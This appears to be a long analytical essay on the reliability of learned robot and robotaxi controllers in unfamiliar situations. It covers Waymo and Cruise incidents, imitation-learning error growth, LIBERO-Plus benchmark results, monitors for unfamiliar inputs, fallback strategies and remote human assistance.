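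The figures support Waymo's claim that its car reacted quickly, but they don't show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed outside a school when children were arriving. For a given braking force, the distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes about the same distance as stopping completely from 16 mph, because 17² − 6² is 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car going just over 1 mph slower, and braking equally hard from the same point, would have stopped before it reached the child.

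That calculation benefits from hindsight, and a rule based on it would have to set a speed for passing every parked vehicle near every school. But if the model driver started at the robot's speed, as in the Chandler simulations, Waymo's comparison leaves out a cautious parent who might have been driving at 10 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations, and if they find a fault, it is more likely to be in how the car approached than in how it braked.

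### Foreseeable situations handled badly

The Cruise crash is the strongest candidate for a truly unfamiliar situation, because few engineers would have thought to test what the car does after another driver knocks a person under it. The situation behind Waymo's first recall may be another. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix minutes apart, because a tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle and the software mispredicted the pickup's path.

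Most of the other situations were foreseeable. Driving handbooks cover stopped school buses, flooded roads, lane closures and officers directing traffic. Pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing are normal in city traffic. Waymo stated in its report on the crash at the Austin junction that the car was within its operational design domain.

A foreseeable kind of situation can still contain details that were absent from a learned controller's training data. Engineers know that road crews close lanes, but they cannot list every arrangement of cones, trucks and temporary signs. Traffic breaks are routine for the California Highway Patrol but may be very rare in a car's training data. In its account of the causes, Waymo does not specify which of its closed-lane failures came from such gaps, so outsiders would need to see the data to know.

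Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because its lights were on. He didn't need to know what the manoeuvre was called or why the police were doing it. A robot could get much of the same protection from a general rule, such as never overtaking a police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights flashing. In several of these failures, the robot lacked a cautious default of this kind, which engineers could have written without predicting the exact scene.

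### Shared faults and unknown frequency

Each of the three Waymo filings on school buses, floods and construction zones lists an estimated 100% of the cars it covers as having the defect. In a mechanical recall, often only a few of the cars covered have the bad part, but Waymo's cars share their software, which is how seven of them could enter closed lanes in one day.

Few of these failures affect crash rates. The 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, and Waymo's crash counts stayed far below the human benchmark in the same period. Investigators can still learn from these incidents, because the same failure could kill a worker standing in the lane.

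The number of known cases is a poor measure of how often such failures happen. The illegal passings in Austin were discovered partly because school buses carry cameras, and a video of the traffic break spread widely online. Waymo also finds incidents through its own monitoring, but nobody files a federal report when a person drives into a coned-off lane. More reports about robots could therefore reflect more failures, closer observation or both.

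A company can use its own driving logs to estimate how often a fault will occur, but the estimate may be very uncertain. Cruise told NHTSA that, without its correction, a collision like the one in San Francisco might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles when the crash happened. At those rates, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in mid-2026, would have between two and 20 such collisions annually.

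## Experiments on learned controllers in changed conditions

Experimenters can move a robot's camera or rearrange the objects on its table and count the failures that follow, while accident investigators have to wait for a robot to fail. Most of these experiments use robot arms, because a simulated arm can repeat a task thousands of times without hurting anybody. The experiments measure one part of new risk, the chance of failure in an unfamiliar situation.

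### How a small error grows

Engineers train many robot controllers by imitation, fitting a model to recordings of an expert so that it predicts the expert's next action. Experts rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the controller moves a gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the next camera image shows a position the expert never visited. The controller's predictions are less reliable there, and its next action may take it further off course.

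Suppose a controller has a probability ε of making an error at each of T steps. If it recovers from every error immediately, it loses Tε steps on average. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected number of lost steps can instead grow as T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a controller that never recovers loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and summing over every t gives at most T²ε.

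With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a controller that recovers immediately loses an average of 0.1 steps per attempt. A controller that never recovers completes 90% of its attempts without an error and loses about half the steps, on average, in the other 10%. Its average loss over all attempts is 4.9 steps, 49 times as many. The simpler formula T²ε gives an upper limit of 10. If the task is twice as long, the average loss doubles to 0.2 steps for the controller that recovers immediately and nearly quadruples to 18.8 for the one that never recovers.

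Better training data can slow this growth. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and retraining it on the answers. They proved that the total error of this method, called DAgger, grows only in proportion to T. But the 2020 paper proves that no method can avoid T² growth on every task, even if it can question the expert. DAgger works well when the expert could still recover from the learner's mistake, but some mistakes, such as pushing a glass off a table, leave the expert no recovery to demonstrate.

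The growth can also be faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) studies controllers that choose from a continuous range of movements, as most robot arms do. In the worst of the tasks constructed for its proof, an early error grows by a factor of at least 17/16 per step, or roughly 380-fold over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Many real tasks are more forgiving. For example, a tapered hole corrects small errors as a peg slides into it.

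### Shortcut learning

A controller can also act correctly in training by relying on a cue that merely accompanied the correct action, which is called shortcut learning. For example, a car may learn to recognise a closed lane by its arrow board rather than by the row of cones. A test won't reveal this if every closure in it has an arrow board.

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested vision-language-action models for shortcuts on a real robot arm. These models are learned controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers trained three of them to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm, then tested swapped pairs of action and object, such as rotating the banana. All three models did almost perfectly on the original pairs,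 but two, π0.5 and OTTER, could not reliably do the swapped ones.

In training, the object alone identified the task, so a model could succeed without learning what "rotate" meant. The researchers designed the third model to receive the object and the skill as separate inputs. They also hid its detailed view of the scene half the time during training, so that it could not depend on the object's appearance. This model transferred the skill reliably, which suggests that engineers can discourage at least this shortcut. However, a training set with only two tasks makes the shortcut unusually easy to learn, and a model trained on many combinations would be more likely to learn the verb.

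### LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm does jobs such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten vision-language-action models on these tasks and then changed one thing at a time. They moved the camera, changed the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced the textures of the table and walls, blurred or fogged the image, or added and moved objects. For six of the ten models, the table gives the percentage of tasks each completed.

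| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
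| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, and changing the starting pose lowered it by 60. New backgrounds lowered it by only 23. The starting-pose test is close to a direct test of compounding error, because it starts the arm in a position the expert never visited. π0 completed 94.2% of the unchanged tasks but only 6.6% of those with a new starting pose.

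Some of the changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away and rotated it around the scene by up to 75 degrees. A low score is less surprising after changes that large than after someone knocks the camera.

A second camera on the arm's wrist, which the researchers did not move, greatly improved results. OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of the moved-camera tasks with a wrist camera, while a version trained without one completed 16.8%. When the researchers blacked out only the scene camera, three models completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

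Several further tests checked whether the models relied on shortcuts. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table hardly affected five of the models, which suggests that they could pick out the right object. Moving that object reduced performance much more, so the models seem to have partly memorised its position.

In the blank-instruction test, OpenVLA-OFT received no words. Its results barely changed on tasks that differ in which object to pick up, and dropped significantly only on the longest tasks. This alone doesn't prove much, since a person could also guess the task if a scene always came with the same one. In the more revealing replaced-target test, the researchers kept the scene but asked for a different object on the table, and success fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, a model picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. A robot that repeats a memorised action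 despite new instructions could be dangerous if somebody nearby is trying to correct it.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. If one change leaves 80% of successes and another leaves 70%, the two together should leave 56% if they act independently. The actual success rates were consistently lower than those calculated this way. In real workplaces, changes often happen together, as when a cleaner moves both the camera and the table.

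The researchers then retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. The new demonstrations had varied the camera but not the starting pose, so the extra data helped mainly with the kinds of change it contained. This is a problem for engineers who don't know what will change.

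### Newer models and revised scores

Newer models score higher. In 2025, the highest overall score without extra training was 69.6% on the final benchmark of 10,030 changed tasks. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5 and 87.8%, the highest score in its comparison, for its own model. That model learns to predict future video, with extra weight on the changes that the robot's own actions cause. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a version of another recent model, ABot-M0, that had no training on the changed tasks.

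These models still fail far more often when something changes. π0.5 fails 3.1% of the unchanged tasks and 14.3% of the changed ones, and ABot-M0's failure rate rises from 3.3% to 20.0%. A model with a high average can also do badly on one kind of change. In the October comparison, X-VLA completes 89.7% of tasks from a new starting pose but 23.4% with a moved camera.

The original test may have overstated some of the drops in success rate. In the October comparison, a rerun of π0 completed 61.0% of the tasks with a moved camera and 40.8% of those with a new starting pose, compared with 13.8% and 6.0% originally on the same benchmark. The rerun may have used a differently trained version of π0, so the gap does not prove that the original test was faulty. Both new scores are still well below the 91.3% that π0 achieved in the rerun with nothing changed.

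Other hardware changes also sharply reduce task completion in tests. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a model called LingBot-VA completes 95% of long tasks with its normal set-up and 36% under the most damaging change.

### Repairing sensitivity to the camera

*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) argues that controllers fail when the camera moves because they process the images incorrectly, not because they can no longer produce the right movements. Li, Zhang and colleagues adjusted only a scale and a shift for each of 2,048 visual features in π0.5, about 4,000 numbers in a model with billions. Training these on one demonstration of each task raised the model's success rate at unseen camera viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million numbers inside the part that processes images raised it to 90.8%, slightly more than adjusting 467 million across the whole model.

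This is good evidence that the controller's learned ability to move was intact. The original controller is still not safe, because the robot will keep acting on misinterpreted camera images until somebody notices that the camera has moved and records new demonstrations.

Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, found that moving a wrist camera by 3 cm could halve a robot's success rate. Their software compensates without new demonstrations by redrawing each image as it would look from the original camera and passing the result to the unchanged controller. In simulation, this raised the success rate of the controller π0.5 from 69.9% to 94.5% when the scene camera was in unfamiliar positions. On a real arm, the method kept success close to its level with the original camera across four tasks. The software needs the positions of both the old and new cameras, and it can fail when the new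 camera's view leaves out something the old one showed.

Another approach trains the controller to choose the same action from any viewpoint. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed the controller two images of the same moment from different positions and penalised it when it would act differently. They disabled the wrist camera to isolate the effect. On the moved-camera tasks in LIBERO-Plus, the success rate reached 87.2%, against 79.8% for a controller trained on the same images without the penalty. The rate fell to 25.8% when they deliberately paired images of different moments, so the gain depends on correct matching.

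The researchers also tested three tasks on a real robot with cameras in new places. The penalty raised the number of successes from 48 to 67 out of 90. With cameras in familiar places, the two controllers did equally well. The method still failed in 16 of 30 attempts to lift headphones off a stand from new viewpoints, often because the camera did not clearly capture the thin headband. In a separate simulation, it did worse than ordinary training when the researchers raised the camera to an angle missing from the training images.

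*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurements of how small camera movements affect success rates. They turned a real robot's camera around its base by up to 15 degrees and repeated five household tasks, such as wiping a table. Each figure in the results table is a success rate over 300 attempts. CamVLA, their own method, estimates the camera's position from the image.

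| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

These changes in camera angle are small enough to happen by accident, and the researchers had already trained the controllers on five viewpoints. CamVLA helps at every angle, but at 15 degrees it still fails about two-thirds of the time. The results are worse than those of Huang and colleagues, but the tasks, cameras and training differ too much for a direct ranking of the methods.

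### Rare situations on the road

In 2025, Waymo released WOD-E2E, a test for learned driving controllers built from 4,021 recorded driving segments totalling about 12 hours. The company selected rare situations, which occur with a frequency below 0.03% in everyday driving. A controller receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a general direction such as "turn left", and must plan a path for the next few seconds. Human raters have scored possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and the controller scores higher the more closely its plan matches the paths they preferred.

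The winner of Waymo's 2025 competition, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored 7.99 on the test scenes. On a separate set of scenes, an earlier version scored nearly as well as the path the recorded car took. A learned controller can therefore make sensible plans in many rare situations, at least by the raters' standards.

The test is open-loop, meaning that the controller's plans never move the car. The controller receives the recorded images however poor its last plan was, so its errors cannot compound. In a closed-loop test, such as LIBERO-Plus, each action changes the controller's next input. A controller with a good open-loop score could still drift out of its lane over a minute of driving. The average score is also a weak measure of safety, because a few disastrous plans would barely lower it.

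### From failed tasks to accidents

Few failures in these experiments would hurt anybody. LIBERO-Plus counts a robot that misses a banana the same as one that hits a person in the face. A score, whether 15% or 90%, can't be converted into an injury rate without knowing what the robot does when it fails, how forcefully it moves and who is nearby. Simulated tests also leave out some real problems, such as worn joints and slippery objects, and occasionally add unrealistic ones. For example, AnyCamVLA's image software worked on the real robot without adjustment but needed further training for LIBERO's artificial-looking pictures.

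The experimenter also decides how often each change occurs. About 16% of the tasks in LIBERO-Plus have a moved camera, but this share is not an estimate of how often cameras move in real kitchens. Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their models could solve, so the remaining tasks are harder than a random sample of changes would be.

The overall failure rate depends on how often the camera moves. In the original results, π0 failed 5.8% of unchanged tasks and 84.2% of those with a moved camera. If someone moves the camera before one task in ten, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 84.2 = 13.6%. If it happens before one task in 1,000, the rate is 5.9%, barely above the rate for unchanged tasks.

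People seldom take the same tests, so the results do not show how much worse a robot is than a person. Someone standing at the table would have little trouble if a camera behind them moved, but they have eyes and a sense of touch that the robot lacks. A fairer comparison would be with a person who operates the arm while watching only its camera images. That person would probably make mistakes too after an unexpected 15-degree camera shift, though they might notice the problem and adjust within a few attempts.

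Differences between the machines partly explain why the experiments may seem at odds with Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A simulated arm in LIBERO typically has two ordinary cameras and learns from about 2,000 demonstrations. Waymo's cars combine many cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so one misleading view matters less. Waymo also has recordings from millions of miles of driving, and detailed maps give its cars the expected positions of lanes before the sensors detect them. Its engineers fix the sensors in known positions, add checks around the learned parts, and limit where the cars may drive. When the cars mishandled freeway construction zones, the company could take them off freeways.

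Crash rates and experiments also measure different things. A crash rate averages over all the situations a fleet meets, nearly all of them familiar, while an experiment measures how often a controller fails in situations deliberately made unfamiliar. Suppose a robotaxi meets a situation once every 10 million miles in which it has a 50% chance of injuring someone. That adds 0.05 injury crashes per million miles, a small part of Waymo's actual rate of 0.67, so the fleet would still look much safer than human drivers.

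Home robots are closer to the conditions of these experiments. They may have only a few cameras, and their owners will move furniture, buy new objects and knock the cameras without telling the manufacturer. But most of the experiments let the controller continue until it succeeds or runs out of time, whereas a robot in service could have a monitor that detects a problem and stops it.

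## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and handing over control

A learned controller does not have to handle every unfamiliar situation if the robot can detect that something is wrong and do something safe instead. Monitoring software, called a monitor, runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when it detects a possible problem. The robot must then decide whether the alarm justifies interrupting its task. If it does, the robot needs a fallback, such as stopping, pulling over, switching to a simpler controller or asking a person for help.

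### Scoring unfamiliarity

Most monitors reduce what the robot senses to a single score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One kind of score measures how much the current scene differs from those in earlier runs. A neural network turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, and similar scenes tend to produce similar lists. The monitor stores the lists from earlier runs and measures how far the current list is from the closest of them. Cones half buried in snow might have no close match, even if the earlier runs included many standard lane closures in daylight.

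Another kind of score measures how much several networks disagree. Engineers train the networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the data determined the answer and disagree elsewhere. If five networks estimate that an obstacle is between 3.9 and 4.1 metres away, the robot can probably rely on them, but not if their estimates range from 2 to 9 metres. Yun and Azizan (2025) point out in *ATOM-CBF* that this takes a lot of computation, because every network has to run each time. The networks can also agree on a wrong answer, because they may all have learned the same shortcut from the shared data.

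A third approach is to predict failure directly, because a robot can succeed at an unfamiliar task. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the internal signals of vision-language-action models during successful and failed attempts. They found that these signals were similar across tasks when a model was failing. They then compared all three kinds of score in simulation. The table gives the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, where random guessing would give 50%.

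| Score | Tasks used to build the monitor | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from past runs (best version) | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Predicted failure (SAFE) | 81.4% | 78.0% |

SAFE's advantage on new tasks is modest on average but large in some cases. In one simulator, SAFE fell only from 90% on familiar tasks to 85% on new ones, while a distance score fell from 88% to 53%, barely better than guessing. SAFE also adds less than a millisecond of computing time, whereas sampling ten actions made one controller take about one and a half times as long to choose each movement.

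SAFE's drawback is that it has to learn from failures. For tests on a real robot arm, the researchers recorded 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks. Failures are easy to collect when they involve dropping a cup, but nobody could collect 30 examples of a robot car hitting a road worker.

### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within a set limit. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, rank the highest score from each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. For n runs and a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉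 from the bottom.

This works however the scores are distributed, as long as the new run is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, a condition called exchangeability. An unfamiliar situation breaks exchangeability. If fog raises the score of every run, a monitor calibrated in clear weather could raise an alarm on nearly all of them, including successful ones. Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, so the mathematical guarantee did not strictly cover their test.

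The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any limit on them. To learn how many real failures a monitor catches, engineers have to test it on real failures, and the result applies only to similar failures.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one minute in 10,000 of a robot's work is novel, and that a monitor detects 99% of the novel minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the ordinary ones. In a million minutes, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 novel minutes and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only about 1% of its alarms (99 of 10,098) are correct.

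In general, if p is the share of novel minutes, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

To make half its alarms right, this monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one ordinary minute in 10,000.

Laboratory tests can hide this problem because they include so many failures. In the tests of SAFE on a real robot arm, half the recorded attempts failed. If a monitor detected 80% of failures and raised false alarms in 20% of successes, 80% of its alarms on such data would be correct. If the robot failed only one task in 100, only about 4% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

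A monitor that is usually wrong can still be useful if responding to it does little harm. With 101 false alarms for every correct one, responding is worthwhile when ignoring a real problem would do more than 101 times the harm of responding needlessly. Easing off the accelerator probably meets that condition, but braking hard on a motorway may not, since another car could hit the robot from behind.

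Engineers can also make the system wait to see whether an alarm persists, which filters out brief errors but delays the response. Uber did this with a one-second pause before emergency braking. At 40 mph, a car travels 18 metres in one second and needs about another 33 metres to stop when braking at 0.5 g.

### No monitor can learn every kind of novelty

Better algorithms will not remove the problem entirely. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether a monitor trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data of any kind. They call detection learnable if, given enough training data, some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best possible monitor in every situation under consideration. They define unfamiliar data as inputs from categories missing from the training set, such as an animal that a classifier was not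 trained to name. Robots face a broader problem, which also includes familiar objects in strange light.

In service, the data are a mixture:

service data = (1 − π) × familiar + π × unfamiliar

The training data come only from the familiar part, so they cannot be used to estimate π, the unfamiliar share, or to determine what the unfamiliar part looks like. Suppose a blurred image could show either a plastic bag, which is in the training set, or an injured bird, which is not. The best monitor would classify the image as familiar in a city where nearly all such images show bags, but raise an alarm in a city where nearly all show birds. If the familiar data are the same in both cities, training produces the same monitor for both, however much familiar data there is, and that monitor must be wrong in one of them.

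The extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be unlearnable even when they never overlap with familiar ones. It also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. For a common type of neural network, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition because it can produce only a finite number of different images, but that number is so large that the result offers little practical reassurance. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different uses rather than expect one to work everywhere.

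Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker definition of learnability from standard learning theory, which does not require the same amount of data to be enough in every case. Under this definition, several of the negative results become positive. However, safety engineers still cannot tell in advance how much data an unknown kind of novelty will require.

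### Switching to a slower controller

A robot that detects an unfamiliar situation may be able to continue with a controller that does not depend on training data. Ward, Paral and colleagues tested this in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (2025) with a simulated drone that had to fly between two points in a cave without hitting anything.

The drone's learned controller uses its training to propose many possible manoeuvres, then simulates each one and blends the best. The safety controller finds a route on a map of the cave, surrounds that route with a chain of obstacle-free spheres and calculates a flight path that stays inside them. A monitor scores how unusual the drone's surroundings are compared with those in training, and the system switches to the safety controller when the score passes a threshold.

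The researchers trained the system on a space with one large block and tested it on a space with 23 pillars. They also trained it on mine tunnels and tested it in a large cavern, using laser scans of real underground sites. Each controller made 100 trips in each place. The table gives the share of successful trips and the average time they took. The standard planner works like the learned controller but generates manoeuvres at random around its previous choice.

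| Controller | Block (familiar) | Pillars (unfamiliar) | Tunnels (familiar) | Cavern (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 100%, 36 s | 71%, 28 s | 88%, 43 s | 76%, 38 s |
| Safety | 100%, 40 s | 94%, 60 s | 93%, 145 s | 86%, 133 s |
| Combined | 99%, 39 s | 92%, 51 s | 92%, 46 s | 84%, 51 s |
| Standard planner | 98%, 35 s | 93%, 37 s | 90%, 46 s | 78%, 41 s |

Among the pillars, the learned controller's success rate fell from 100% to 71%, while the safety controller's fell only to 94%. The combined system closed most of the gap between them. In the cavern, it was almost as reliable as the safety controller and more than twice as fast.

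The case for switching has weaknesses, however. The standard planner, which uses neither learning nor a monitor, did as well as the combined system among the pillars and finished sooner. In the cavern, the combined system did six percentage points better than that planner, but with only 100 trips each, the difference could be due to chance. The safety controller also relies on a map, which a drone exploring an unknown cave would not have.

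Yun and Azizan note that switching can also come too late. They instead keep the same controller and widen the robot's safety margin as its uncertainty grows. In simulation, they trained a small car's obstacle detector on small round obstacles, then sent the car towards much larger squares, triangles and stars. With a standard safety filter, which changes the steering and speed only as much as needed to avoid a collision, the car crashed in 18% of 1,000 runs and got stuck in another 18%. The car never crashed when the margin grew with uncertainty.

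Better detection of unfamiliar obstacles can make a robot less useful if the robot's response does not suit the detector. One version of the method measured uncertainty by disagreement among networks, and the other used an estimate from a single network, which needed less computation. The disagreement score was better at telling unfamiliar obstacles from familiar ones, but it left the car stuck in 66% of runs, compared with 4% for the single-network score. The disagreement score rose so sharply near an unfamiliar obstacle that the car could find no route that counted as safe.

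### Backing up before an accident

A robot arm can often also retrace its movements and try again. In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this without changing the learned controller. It predicts how likely two kinds of hazard are and how soon each would occur. Body hazards are collisions, uncontrolled movements and the arm getting stuck, while object hazards include dropping something or knocking it over. About once a second, the system chooses whether to let the controller continue, save the arm's current position as safe, or move the arm back to a saved position. The controller picks its movements partly at random, so its next attempt may go differently.

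The researchers compared SafeLoop with SAFE on 24 simulated tasks, with 384 runs per method.

| Method | Tasks completed | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New attempt without backing up | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then back up | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

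All three methods that stop or back up cut hazards sharply. SafeLoop had 26 runs with an object hazard, while SAFE with backing up had 38, perhaps because SAFE's score often rose only after the arm had dropped the object. SAFE did slightly better on body hazards, with 17 runs against 20. These differences are small enough to be chance, and SafeLoop's developers ran the comparison, so it does not show that SafeLoop is better. The evidence for backing up is stronger. When the arm instead chose a new movement from where it was, body hazards remained three times as common as with SafeLoop, because an arm wedged against something often cannot get free by trying another movement.

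Lou and colleagues also tried stopping the arm permanently whenever their predictor flagged a hazard, but the arm then completed almost no tasks. This is probably the base-rate problem again, since a long task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

On a real robot, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% across three tasks, such as stacking cups, without lowering the success rate. Its predictor first needed retraining on labelled images from that robot. New types of hazard would need new examples, so the system offers less protection against dangers nobody anticipated. Moving the arm back also cannot undo damage that has already happened, such as a broken glass.

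### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm can usually stop without hurting anyone, though perhaps not if it is holding a pan of hot oil. A drone that switches off its motors in flight will fall. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. Pulling over can also be dangerous, and a Cruise robotaxi that had run over a woman dragged her while doing so. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state a vehicle should reach after a failure. To find that state, a robot needs some understanding of its surroundings, which it may no longer have after the failure.

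On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and a backlog built up. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo said that its cars wait until someone answers, and that 829 of them had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

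City officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes in Waymo's data, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This averages about two per car. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo told the regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

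The number of remote workers limits how many cars can keep moving. The staff a fleet needs is roughly

cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, and an answer takes half a minute. Four workers could keep up if the requests arrived evenly, and the company employs five times as many, 20. If a power cut makes each moving car ask every five minutes, the fleet needs 80 workers to keep all its cars moving. The 20 workers can answer only 40 requests a minute, which is enough for 200 moving cars. The other 600 cars are stopped at any given time, and each request takes an average of 15 minutes to be answered.

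These numbers are invented, but they show why a system that works on ordinary days can fail suddenly. Staffing plans rely on most cars not needing help at the same time, but in a power cut they can all need it at once. Waymo said its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The cars apparently worked as designed, but the designers had assumed that someone would answer quickly.

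Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce requests for human help, which is cheaper than keeping dozens of extra workers on call. It also removes a human check from some crossings, and Waymo has not published how often that check prevented mistakes.

Managing the queue better could help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Workers need to know which car is holding up the rest, because answering a blocked car first achieves nothing. He also says that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice in a way a human driver would not, because it still depends on a person to reach safety.

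Remote help also requires a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the road. Waymo reported a backlog of requests, which suggests that many got through in December. In a worse disaster they might not, so each car needs a way to get out of the road without remote help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says the outage highlights the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

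### A person as the backup

Many robots rely on a person who is already present, such as the driver of a Level 2 car. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the weakness of this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the problems they found hardest. The operator also has to watch for failures, but people struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operator's skills also fade from lack of use.

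As automation becomes more reliable, people get less practice at taking over. If a car needs the driver to take over once every ten hours, someone who drives 300 hours a year gets 30 chances to practise each year. If it happens once every 1,000 hours, they get one chance about every three years. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

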